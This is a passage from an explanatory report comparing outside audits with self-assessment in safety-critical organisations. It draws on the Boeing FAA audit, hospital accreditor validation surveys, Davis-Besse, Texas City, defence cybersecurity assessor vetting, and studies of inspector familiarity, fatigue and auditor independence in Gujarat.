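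Boeing failed 33 of the 89 parts of the FAA's audit that dealt with its production, according to *Boeing promises to work with employees to correct quality lapses* (Koenig, 2024). *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (Axios, 2024) reports that Spirit failed 7 of 13, and that the head of the FAA said the problems went beyond "paperwork issues". The FAA later sent Boeing a 116-page letter that alleged 97 failures to comply with requirements at Boeing and 21 at Spirit. Many of the details come from *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a memo by the majority's staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who picked out findings they considered troubling.

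There seems to be no public count of how many of the 97 were already in Boeing's records. But the memo quotes several cases in which people at Boeing knew about the problem. One mechanic took a one-inch piece of a ruler out of his wallet to measure a gap. It was unauthorised and uncalibrated, and he had used it for at least three years. He said the other door mechanics did the same, and he was teaching the method to a trainee. A quality inspector had watched him do it. The mechanics had told the company they lacked the right tool, "with no resolution".

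Another mechanic had noticed that an installation plan referred to the wrong section. He said managers had told him they did not have time to fix it. A third marked a step as complete although the floor layout prevented him from taking the measurement. He had also raised the problem with managers.

The people who did the work at Boeing had found all three of these weaknesses, but the company had failed to turn their knowledge into a finding that somebody had to act on. Whether insiders "missed" the weaknesses therefore depends on who counts as an insider. Researchers could count such cases as discoveries by outsiders if they compare the FAA's findings with Boeing's official records, but not if they compare them with what the mechanics knew.

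Boeing had also identified one of the main problems in its own analyses, though the individual failures may have been new. The FAA recorded 23 examples of employees who failed to follow processes or lacked proficiency. When it reviewed the root causes Boeing had given for earlier FAA cases over three years, this was the most common one.

Other findings look more like problems that insiders had missed. One Boeing procedure for moving parts between unfinished aircraft included no step for checking whether the parts were defective. Another allowed quality staff to delete records that federal rules required the company to keep for more than ten years. An employee who followed either procedure exactly would have had no reason to suspect a problem, but an FAA inspector could find it by comparing the procedure with the regulations.

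Boeing had also weakened its own checks. It cut 900 quality inspectors in 2019 and 2020, and in some areas workers inspected their own work. The comparison is therefore between a poor internal system and an unusually thorough outside audit, carried out after an accident. The FAA carries out at least 18 routine audits a year at Renton. If it kept to that rate, it made more than 50 while the mechanics were using their home-made gauge.

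### Why outsiders see more

Direct testing has the best evidence behind it. The Houston centre found bad plans by measuring the dose, and an FAA inspector found the ruler by watching a mechanic take a measurement. Neither had to rely on a record that someone had made the check. But this advantage comes from the method at least as much as from the outsider, because insiders could test their own work in the same way. The bus company, for example, could have a supervisor turn up on a night shift and watch a mechanic refit a wheel.

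Outsiders can also compare sites. OSART teams judge a plant against IAEA standards and the best international practice, which can be stricter than national rules. They found shortcomings in the control and storage of chemicals at 8 of the 15 plants. Staff who had worked at only one of those plants may have thought its storeroom was normal, but they may equally have known about the shortcomings and put off the expense of fixing them.

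It is less clear that staff speak more freely to outsiders. Wahlström and colleagues thought that confidentiality helped in WANO's reviews, and OSART teams found that managers at 3 plants did not encourage staff to report deficiencies. An outsider may well hear more at such a plant. The Boeing mechanics told the FAA about problems with their tools and instructions, but they said they had already told their managers. The difference in these cases was that the FAA wrote down what the mechanics said and required the company to respond.

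### What insiders see better

Workarounds are easiest to see for the people who use them. Every door mechanic at Renton apparently knew about the home-made gauges, but the FAA learned of them only because an inspector was there when someone took one out of a wallet. Such knowledge doesn't automatically reach a self-assessment, especially if a manager fills it in alone. Boeing got some of it by surveying about 2,100 production staff in May 2024. Only 47 per cent responded favourably to the statement that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards, and 37 per cent gave neutral or unfavourable answers about whether they had the tools and materials they needed. The survey shows how much a company can learn from its own staff, but it came after the audit, so it does not show that Boeing knew beforehand.

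Insiders are also there between assessors' visits. By the end of 2018, the IAEA had carried out 204 OSART missions at 116 plants in 35 years, fewer than two per plant. If the bus company lost its second night mechanic at one depot for six months, the mechanic's colleagues would know on the first night, but an assessor who visited every four years, as WANO does with plants, would have only about a one in eight chance of visiting in that time.

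Because insiders are constantly present, they report many issues. The Department of Energy (2020) reviewed the contractor that runs the Nevada National Security Site, where the US government carries out nuclear weapons work, and noted that the contractor itself identified about 1,000 issues a year. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 17 issues of an average OSART mission, because one OSART issue may cover dozens of small defects. In radiotherapy, too, the in-house check covers far more treatments than the outside one. The 2.3 per cent of plans that failed at Pulliam and colleagues' institution come to about 300 in six years. Even if some were false alarms, a phantom that most hospitals irradiate only once or twice in a decade could not have caught the rest.

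There is less evidence on near misses, and outsiders have no obvious way to count those that nobody reports. If a bus driver notices a loose wheel nut and tightens it before setting off, an assessor who arrives a month later will learn about it only if the driver tells someone. Outsiders can, however, assess how the organisation treats the reports it gets. At 4 of the 15 plants, OSART teams found that staff did not always investigate events deeply or quickly enough, and at 3 plants they did not track events well enough to notice a worsening trend.

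## What do outside assessors miss?

An outside team can find weaknesses that insiders overlooked and still miss others. Accident inquiries describe many such omissions, but favourable audits that turn out to be right don't lead to inquiries, so the inquiries can't show how often outside assessors miss something serious. Sending a second outside team to the same place soon after the first, and comparing their findings, gives a better idea. In 1972 the US Congress required this kind of check on the country's main hospital accreditor, and the results are public.

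### Two surveys of the same hospital

Medicare is the American public health insurance scheme, mainly for older people. To take part, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. A state agency can inspect it, or it can pay a private accreditor to do so. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the scheme and approves the accreditors. According to its *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), 82 per cent of participating hospitals used a private accreditor in 2021. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, covered more than 2,900 hospitals.

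To check the accreditors, CMS had state surveyors carry out full surveys at a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. This is a much better test of what the first team missed than nuclear and cybersecurity reviews provide, because the second team in those reviews usually starts from the first team's list.

CMS then looked for serious deficiencies that the state had reported and the accreditor had not. A deficiency is serious if it substantially limits a hospital's capacity to give adequate care or harms patients' health and safety. If the accreditor had reported a comparable problem but called it minor, CMS did not count it as missed.

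These are the results for the 2019 fiscal year, which ended in September 2019. The last column is calculated from CMS's counts.

| Type of facility | Second surveys | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Missed, as a share of all surveys | Missed, as a share of surveys with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
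| Critical access hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

CMS publishes a disparity rate, which is the share of all surveys in which the accreditor missed a serious deficiency that state surveyors found. The rate is 8 per cent for home health agencies and 42 per cent for hospitals, but it is low for home health agencies because few of them had a serious deficiency to miss. State surveyors found one at only 8 of the 84 agencies, partly because home health nurses work in patients' homes rather than in a building that could fail a fire inspection. The accreditor had missed the deficiency at 7 of those 8 agencies.

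The latest hospital rate is 45 per cent (18 of 40 surveys), for October 2019 to early March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the programme. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026) confirms that these second surveys stayed suspended, so the figure is more than six years old. By CMS's account, the rates for most types of facility had already been above an acceptable level since 2000.

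### Objections to the hospital rate

The 88 per cent figure counts a whole survey as missed if accreditors missed even one deficiency. They did much better on individual faults. In 139 hospital surveys over the two years, state surveyors cited problems in 960 fire-safety categories. Accreditors' misses in the five categories they missed most often made up about 22 per cent of the 960 and 62 per cent of all misses, so accreditors must have missed about 35 per cent in total and found the other 65 per cent.

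The two figures are compatible. The state surveyors cited about seven fire-safety categories per hospital. An accreditor with a 65 per cent chance of finding each of seven separate faults would find all seven only about 5 per cent of the time.

The gap of up to 60 days also counts against accreditors because, as CMS acknowledges, some faults may have appeared after they left. Repairs made during the gap can also inflate the apparent miss rate. Suppose a hospital has ten serious faults. The accreditor finds seven, and the hospital repairs five of these before the state surveyors arrive. The surveyors find the five that remain, three of which the accreditor missed. The accreditor appears to have missed 60 per cent of the faults, although it missed only 30 per cent of the original ten.

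Like the radiotherapy study in the previous section, the comparison also runs in only one direction. CMS gives accreditors no credit for faults that only they found. Two equally good teams that found different faults would each look poor if judged against the other's list. The rate therefore shows that accreditors missed a good deal, but not that state surveyors would have missed less.

Small samples make the rates for individual accreditors unreliable. The state surveys counted against DNV, a smaller competitor of the Joint Commission, in 3 of 7 hospitals (43 per cent) in 2019 and 6 of 9 (67 per cent) in 2020. With so few hospitals, the rise could easily be chance. CMS also cautions that a high rate does not necessarily mean an accreditor has performed badly.

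None of these objections fully explains the result. Buildings change little in 60 days, yet accreditors missed a serious problem with the building in about a quarter of the hospital surveys. They also missed a serious problem with care or management in about a quarter of the surveys.

CMS is now replacing the method. Under the 2026 rule, observers will go with the accreditor's team and judge its work directly, which the American Hospital Association (AHA) describes as a way to reduce the burden on hospitals. The Joint Commission's *Understanding CMS Validation Surveys and Disparity Rates* explains that each surveyor will have an observer throughout the visit, and that the observers will not conduct their own survey. An observer may see why a surveyor misses a fault, for example because the surveyor never opens a certain door. But there will be no second list of faults to compare with the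 first, and surveyors who know they are being watched have good reason to be more thorough than usual. The new disparity rate may well be lower even if ordinary surveys stay the same.

### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

Two well-known cases show how serious weaknesses can survive repeated checks. In 2002 a cavity was found in the steel lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through nozzles in the lid, and the acid had corroded the steel.

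*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of lessons from the case, reports that a task force judged this near miss preventable. The task force blamed the NRC, the nuclear industry and the plant's owner for failing to follow up properly on earlier experience. The owner had also not made sure that safety issues got enough attention, and the NRC had not used information that it already had, or could have obtained, when it assessed the plant's safety.

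The regulator had already written to plants about corrosion from boric acid, and the industry had made a long-term commitment to run programmes to control it. But *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, reports that the plant did not carry out its programme adequately, and that the NRC did not adequately review whether the industry was keeping its commitments. An inspector could have learned that Davis-Besse had a corrosion programme just by asking, but would have had to look at the reactor lid, or at staff records of its condition, to learn whether the programme worked.

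Inspectors' expectations probably mattered too. Only two such cases had occurred before, both in 1987, and the damage surprised the NRC and the industry. An inspector would hardly expect a hazard seen only twice in fifteen years, even if those two cases were enough to get it included in a programme.

The industry's own reviewers, at INPO, are harder to judge because their reports are confidential. Ideastream Public Media (2002) described one on Davis-Besse that had leaked to the New York Times. In it, INPO blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem. If the problem was widespread, outsiders can't tell whether INPO's reviewers had missed it or had reported it privately without getting it fixed.

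Causes are easier to see after an accident. Once people know that acid has eaten through the steel, an old note about a leak looks like an obvious warning, but before the discovery it was one of many notes about possible problems. The task force's conclusion that the damage was preventable is convincing because the plant had already promised to control this hazard. A few ambiguous records alone would have been weaker evidence.

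### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. All those who died were in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to a drum that vented flammable liquid and vapour straight into the air, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The board found that cost had discouraged managers from replacing the drum with a flare system, which would have burned off such releases. Anyone who walked round the site could have seen both the drum and the trailers, though it would have taken an engineer to recognise the danger of having them so close together.

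BP ordered a 25 per cent cut in fixed spending at its refineries soon after it acquired Texas City in 1999. The board published more than 20 documents from its investigation, including BP's own safety audits and reviews, and many detailed the effects of the cuts. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported the board's conclusion that BP had known about safety lapses at the refinery years before the explosion.

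Texas City is therefore a poor example of assessors missing a weakness. BP's auditors had recorded at least some of the problems, and its managers had not fixed them. If assessments are classified by who employs the assessor, these audits were also self-assessments.

BP's managers did miss an important flaw in how they measured safety. After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its report on all five of BP's American refineries was published as *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007). As Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal, the panel found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. A refinery can have fewer falls and cuts every year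 while its vessels and valves deteriorate.

The panel identified a weakness in safety culture at all five refineries, but only after the explosion, when it had a broad remit and everyone was paying attention. Outsiders can therefore recognise such a weakness under those conditions, but a routine audit in 2004 might have missed it.

### Announced visits

Most organisations know when assessors are coming, and some can influence the date. When CMS (2026) announced its new rule, it said some accreditors had told health facilities about surveys in advance or let them choose periods when no survey would take place. The rule defines what counts as an unannounced survey.

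Managers who have notice of an assessment can hide weaknesses in staffing and behaviour more easily than weaknesses in buildings and old records, because they can change staffing and behaviour for a few days. For example, a bus depot with two weeks' warning can borrow a second mechanic for the nights of the visit, so the assessors will see two people check every wheel. Correcting six years of job cards would be harder.

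Letting an organisation choose the dates of its assessments can hide more from assessors than giving it notice of them. Suppose a depot is short of mechanics every August. Assessors who come in a random month have a one in twelve chance of seeing the shortage on each visit, but if the manager can rule out August, they will never see it.

Advance notice probably doesn't account for most of the building faults that hospital accreditors missed. Staff can move boxes away from a sprinkler the day before a survey, but few hospitals could build a missing fire barrier in that time. An unannounced visit doesn't remove the problem entirely either, because staff change their behaviour as soon as the assessors walk in. To measure the effect of notice, an accreditor could choose at random which visits to announce and compare what its surveyors find.

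### Small samples and short visits

Assessors usually read only a small part of the records at each site. Suppose a depot has 1,000 job cards, of which 20 carry a false signature, and an assessor picks 20 cards at random. The assessor has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no false ones. If 100 of the cards were false, the chance would fall to about 12 per cent. A small sample can show that a fault is not very common, but a rare fault can be enough to cause an accident.

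Assessors also see only a sample of an organisation's time, and complaints can reveal what happens between visits. When state agencies investigated complaints about accredited hospitals between 2019 and 2021, they reported 1,210 serious deficiencies. The most common concerned patients' rights (388), nursing (206) and infection control (144), according to CMS. Building problems, which accreditors missed most often in the full surveys, were not among the five most common deficiencies in the complaint investigations.

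This difference arises partly because people complain about how staff treat them but rarely about fire barriers, and surveyors who follow up a complaint investigate the problem it describes. Poor nursing on one night in March is also very hard to find in a June survey unless someone reports it.

### Documents in place of practice

Assessors can check a document quickly and cite it easily as evidence. Watching the work takes longer, and they may have to wait for it to happen. A team short of time therefore tends to check that a programme exists and spend less effort on whether staff carry it out. At Davis-Besse, for example, corrosion continued while the promise to control it stayed on file.

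Corrections can have the same fault. If assessors find that the night mechanic signs twice, the depot may respond by rewriting its procedure and having all its staff sign the new version. The next team will find a better procedure and a complete list of signatures, so the finding will look closed, but the wheels will be no safer unless the depot has also hired a second mechanic.

An assessor can guard against this by asking what would be different on the night shift if the correction had worked. Here, the roster would show a second person's name, which a new procedure could not achieve by itself.

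### Hazards that the standard leaves out

Assessors look for what their standard covers. A standard for refitting wheels may require a torque wrench, two mechanics and a job card but have no rule about wheel studs that have begun to crack, so a fully compliant depot could still have a wheel come off a vehicle.

BP's reliance on injury rates had a similar effect, although this was the company's choice of measure and not a published standard. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the hazard was known and the NRC had asked for a programme against it. The checks on that programme failed, so adding a hazard to a standard is not enough unless someone then looks for it.

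Insiders who assess themselves against the same standard have the same gap. They may know about the cracked studs from their daily work, but they have nowhere to report them if the form has no question about studs. Outsiders who have seen a similar failure elsewhere may think to ask. Either group can do better if the assessment includes an open question, such as what staff think is most likely to cause the next accident.

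### Softened findings

Assessors sometimes record a weakness but underrate its severity. CMS found cases in which accreditors had graded a deficiency lower than the evidence in their own survey reports warranted. They had called it minor when it was serious, or serious when it put patients in immediate danger.

A facility that applies to join Medicare through an accreditor must be refused if even one deficiency in its first survey is graded serious, but it can pass with minor ones and a plan to correct them. Accreditors reported 295 refusals in 2021, and CMS warned that grading deficiencies too low may have reduced this number.

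CMS does not say why the grades were too low. A surveyor may have misunderstood the scale or given in after an argument with the hospital, and the hospital's fee may also have influenced the grade. Managers whose bonuses depend on an audit score also have a reason to spend their time with the assessors arguing about it. CMS could spot the low grades because the surveyors had written down what they saw.

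Accreditors can also fail to act on weaknesses that others have already found. According to CMS, some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare had expelled them for failing to meet its requirements. Patients who relied on that accreditation would have thought all was well. The Wall Street Journal raised concerns about accreditors' performance in 2017, which led CMS to investigate. The new rule takes effect in June 2027 and requires accreditors to withdraw accreditation from any facility that Medicare has expelled.

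### Would insiders have found these weaknesses?

A weakness that outside assessors miss is an argument for self-assessment only if insiders would have found it. At Davis-Besse, the plant's staff had far better access to the reactor than any inspector, and the owner was responsible for the corrosion programme, yet the programme failed. A self-assessment by the same managers would probably have recorded that the programme was in place and missed that it was failing.

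Insiders at Texas City had found serious problems, so the reply fails there. But BP's audits did not lead to enough repairs, so the case does not favour self-assessment either. An outside report might have had the same result unless it went to someone with the power to force a change.

In the hospital surveys, one team of outsiders reported faults that another team had not, so an outside assessor could find them. Hospital staff may have known about many of them too. A nurse could easily notice that boxes always block a fire exit, though she might not know that a gap above the ceiling tiles breaks the fire code. CMS did not collect hospitals' own lists of their faults. If it had asked each hospital for a sealed self-assessment before the accreditor arrived, it could have compared that list with the two outside teams' lists and counted how many of the faults the accreditors missed were on it.

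## Do training, experience and independence make outside assessors more accurate?

Hospital accreditors missed many serious faults. To prevent this, people who run assessment schemes require courses and examinations, value long experience, and try to keep assessors independent of the organisations they assess. These measures deal with different causes of error. More training can help an assessor who misunderstands the standard, but not one who sees a weakness and leaves it out to keep a client.

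### Becoming a defence cybersecurity assessor

In the US defence department's CMMC scheme, private firms check many of the contractors that must meet the 110 security requirements described earlier. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) sets out how people qualify as assessors. Candidates first take approved courses and pass examinations to become certified professionals, who may work on an assessment only under supervision. After the department confirms that they are US citizens, they take more courses and examinations to become certified assessors. A certified assessor leads the team and is responsible for its conclusions.

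The firm itself has to meet 12 requirements. It must pass background checks, carry insurance and sign a code of professional conduct. At the time of the audit, it also needed a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead, who watches the team at work and checks that its report is accurate and complete. The firm must also pass the same assessment it wants to carry out on others.

The department's own assessors run that last test, and some firms applying to judge other companies against the 110 requirements are not ready for it. One candidate, assessed in December 2022, had not properly implemented 23 of the requirements. In early 2024 the assessors advised against testing one of four candidates because it had misinterpreted the requirements.

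The department left most of the remaining checks to the Cyber AB, a private non-profit whose subsidiary oversees the courses and examinations. The department pays nothing for this contract, and assessment firms pay fees for the right to do the work. If the Cyber AB depends on those fees, it has a reason to admit more firms. The inspector general did not claim that fees had influenced any decision.

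### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's staff used random numbers to pick 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023, and read their application files. They were satisfied with most of the checks but found these gaps:

| What the Cyber AB should have confirmed | Firms with a gap, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The firm has signed the agreement and code of conduct | 2 |
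| The quality control lead is certified | 4 |
| A certified assessor works for the firm | 7 |
| A certified quality control lead works for the firm | 10 |

The Cyber AB confirmed that someone worked for a firm by checking that their business email address matched the firm's usual format. A former employee whose email account still existed would pass this check. The firms may well have signed the two missing agreements, which may have disappeared when the Cyber AB changed computer systems in 2022. The Cyber AB's chief executive said it had not strictly enforced the rule that quality control leads be certified because it did not believe they needed technical skills. Department officials said they had explained the requirement verbally, but they had never put it in writing.

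These gaps don't show that the 11 firms were bad at assessing, because the auditors did not examine any of their work for contractors. A quality control lead may be excellent without a certificate. But contractors and buyers who trust the certificate are relying on a check that nobody did properly.

The auditors learned more about accuracy when they accompanied the department's own assessors to three candidate firms. They read the same policies, took part in the interviews, and agreed with 328 of the 330 ratings (more than 99 per cent). Both disagreements were about a requirement to disable user and group accounts after a defined period without use. One firm had not defined a period, and the assessors passed it because it had only two employees. The other had a 90-day rule for individual users but none for group accounts, which several people share. The assessors passed it because they had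 long interpreted group accounts as prohibited, although neither the standard nor the department's guidance prohibits them.

A single unmet requirement is enough to fail a firm. Two of the three firms should therefore have failed by the auditors' reading, even though the auditors and assessors agreed almost completely. Defence officials later conceded the first case but disputed the second, saying that the firm's cloud service did not allow group accounts. The auditors kept their finding because officials supplied no supporting documents. Three assessments are too few to estimate an error rate, but at least one had the wrong result.

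The department has since tightened some rules. Quality reviewers must now be certified assessors and may not review assessments they worked on. Officials told the auditors that every firm would need fresh authorisation before it began assessments under the final scheme. Even so, five of the inspector general's ten recommendations were unresolved when the audit came out, including one to check employment records. The department preferred to rely on an international standard for accreditation bodies, which the Cyber AB does not have to meet until December 2026 at the earliest. Mistakes now have more serious consequences because certification became a condition of some contracts on 10 November 2025, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026).

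### Calibration

A certificate shows that someone once passed an examination, but two certified assessors may still apply the standard differently. Calibration means training and checking assessors so that they apply the same standard to the same evidence. The bus company could do it in five steps:

1. Experienced assessors prepare files on 20 practices in wheel refitting, with job cards, rosters and notes of interviews. They plant weaknesses in eight of the practices and write a key that gives the right rating and the reason for it.
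2. Each trainee rates all 20 alone, so that nobody can copy a confident colleague.
3. The trainer compares each trainee's ratings with the key.
4. The group discusses every difference. Trainees point to the evidence they used, which sometimes reveals a mistake in the key or an unclear sentence in the standard.
5. The trainees rate a new set of files, because the old ones would only test their memory.

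Suppose two trainees get these results in the third step:

| | Weaknesses found | Weaknesses missed | False findings | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 3 | 0 | 17 of 20 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 4 | 13 of 20 |

Anna and Ben both found 63 per cent of the planted weaknesses, but they need different help. Anna may be too lenient, or may not have compared the job cards with the roster. Ben also reports weaknesses that aren't there, so he needs a clearer idea of what the standard requires. Unlike kappa, the key also shows the trainer which of them is right.

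However, this method works only if the answer key is correct. If the defence department had calibrated its assessors on group accounts before the audit, the trainers would probably have put their own misreading into the key, and new assessors would have learned it. Auditors from outside the team found the mistake because they read the standard afresh. Officials then promised to email the whole organisation about the requirement, cover it in a regular training session and revise the assessors' course. They also agreed to review a quarter of the assessments of candidate firms from the previous two years. The DoD Inspector General wanted them to retest the requirement at every authorised firm, since a better course does not correct past assessments that passed firms by mistake.

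Prepared files also make the job easier than it is on site. Anna can learn to compare the roster with the job cards because the trainer has put both in the folder, but at a real depot she would have to think of asking for the roster. Psychologists use a similar method, called frame-of-reference training, to teach managers to rate employees' job performance. Research on it has the same limitation, because it concerns how people judge behaviour they have been shown, whereas an assessor first has to find the evidence. A harder test would send trainees to a working depot where the trainers already know of several weaknesses.

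### Inspectors who come back to the same plant

Inspectors who have seen many factories should be better at recognising a bad one, but they can also become too used to a particular factory. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) separated the effects of broad experience and familiarity with one plant in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, using seven years of records on American medical device plants. The inspectors work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the plants neither choose nor pay them. Because a faulty device can injure a patient, the study is more relevant to safety-critical organisations than most research on inspectors.

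Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* (2017) describes research that compared 4,767 inspections of 2,244 plants with 2,863 later device recalls. On an inspector's first visit to a plant, a good result was associated with a 31 per cent lower risk of a recall than a poor result. From the same inspector's second visit onwards, the result no longer predicted recalls. Whatever the result, the risk of a recall was 21 per cent higher after an inspector's second visit than after the first, and 57 per cent higher after the third.

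The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* reports that inspectors' experience at other plants made almost no difference to the risk of a recall in most of the calculations. In one calculation, which in effect compared inspectors with themselves at other times, the risk was about 1 per cent lower for each inspection they had done elsewhere. That small difference could add up over a career. General experience may therefore help a little, while the harm comes from familiarity with one site.

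Nearly three-quarters of the return visits were back to back, with the same inspector having made the previous visit. The rise in recalls came from these visits. When a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the returning inspector's experience of the site was associated with a lower risk. This may be because returning inspectors tend to look in the same places as before, so anything they missed the first time goes unnoticed until someone else inspects the plant. Siemsen also suggested that a plant may relax its standards when it knows its inspector well. Selting's warning about "home blindness" among insiders may therefore apply to outsiders as well.

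Inspectors familiar with a plant imposed official action, the most serious outcome, about as often as newcomers did. An FDA manager who monitored only each inspector's rate of official action would have missed that the familiar inspectors' results no longer distinguished good plants from bad ones.

The FDA did not assign inspectors to plants at random, so it might have sent the same people back to plants that were already in trouble. The researchers found little sign of this. A plant's previous inspection result and recent recalls did not predict how familiar its inspector was with the plant. Plants whose products needed the strictest type of approval did have more familiar inspectors, but the researchers adjusted for this. The pattern also held among routine inspections alone. Unmeasured differences between plants could still explain part of it.

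Ball and his colleagues estimated that the FDA could avoid about 100 recalls a year, for $800,000 in extra travel, by never sending an inspector to the same plant twice. That estimate holds only if familiarity causes the recalls. Smaller schemes may have too few inspectors for this rule. The finding about visits by a colleague suggests that they could instead avoid sending the same inspector twice in a row, though the researchers found that this brought less benefit than the stricter rule.

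Restaurant inspections also point to an effect of familiarity, although restaurant kitchens are very different from reactors and operating theatres. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found in raw data from Florida between 2003 and 2010 that inspectors new to a restaurant tended to report 27 per cent more violations than returning inspectors. The raw figures can mislead, because a returning inspector will have fewer violations to report if the restaurant corrected its faults after the first inspection. The study of medical devices avoids this problem by using recalls, which do not depend on what the inspector chose to record.

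### Tired inspectors

Two inspections by the same well-trained person can differ because of when they take place. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, examined thousands of inspections of restaurants and other food businesses. Inspectors reported 3.15 per cent fewer violations at each successive inspection of the day. At that rate, the fifth business would receive about 12 per cent fewer than if it had come first. Inspectors also reported about 5 per cent fewer violations when the visit might keep them at work beyond their usual hours. The researchers checked whether inspectors were leaving the cleaner businesses until last, but this did not explain the decline.

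Inspectors were also influenced by the place they had just inspected. Each extra violation there raised the count at the next, unrelated business by about 1.5 per cent, so ten extra violations in one kitchen would raise the next count by about 16 per cent.

The published version of *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* estimates that inspectors would detect 11 per cent more violations if schedules removed the effects of the working day and doubled the influence of the previous visit. Tiredness is a convincing explanation for the working-day effects, because a tired inspector has an obvious reason to skip a check. The influence of the previous visit is harder to interpret. An inspector who has just left a filthy kitchen may be more alert at the next one, or may judge it too harshly. The estimate assumes that the extra violations are real, but only a second inspection of the same business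 could show whether they are.

The restaurant data are large enough to show an effect of tiredness that the small study at the aircraft manufacturer could have missed, and the remedy is simple to apply. An appraisal team could examine the work it considers most dangerous on the first morning, and end each day's interviews early enough that nobody skips questions to get home.

Ibanez and Toffel also review earlier research, including a 2016 paper by Short, Toffel and Hugill, that linked the number of violations inspectors report to their training, length of service, gender and previous visits to the site. Results evidently depend on who inspects, but an inspector who reports more violations is not necessarily more accurate.

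### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Trained and alert assessors may still fail to report problems they see if the organisation they assess can replace them. The best test of this is an experiment in Gujarat, India, where auditors measured pollution at plants that were mostly textile factories. This is not safety-critical work, but unlike the other studies of assessors, the experiment had random assignment and an independent measurement of what the auditors should have reported.

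Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and sends the readings to the state regulator. The scheme's rules already included good safeguards. Each team had four members with suitable degrees, and the regulator recertified it every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. However, the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

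Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator and took all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They assigned 233 at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

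- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings at the same plants, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
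- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges measured in both groups. These approximate percentages come from their results for all pollutants together:

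| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors' readings of suspended particles, a common air pollutant, placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the legal limit, while the back-checks found only 19 per cent there. A reading in that band makes a plant appear compliant without being suspiciously low. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors placing 39 per cent of plants in the band, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

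Some of the gap may have arisen without any dishonesty by the auditors. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were, so they could run their filters properly on the day of the audit. But plants could do this under both systems, so it can't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new one. It also would not explain why so many readings fell just below the limit.

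In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new system. Each firm had the same training and certificates whichever plant it visited, so a lack of skill cannot have been the main problem. When the researchers compared each firm with itself and also subtracted the back-check readings, the estimate was somewhat smaller and too imprecise to rule out chance, so the result for all firms together is more reliable.

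More honest reports also seem to have led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution on average than plants under the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserves its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

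### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and the accuracy bonus, because every plant under the new system got all of them. The fee was also almost twice what plants usually paid. A regulator that copied only one part might not get the same result.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If a central fund paid auditors more but nobody checked their readings, a plant could bribe its auditor, who could keep both payments. If auditors were assigned at random but paid very little, they still could not afford to take the samples. This reasoning is sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

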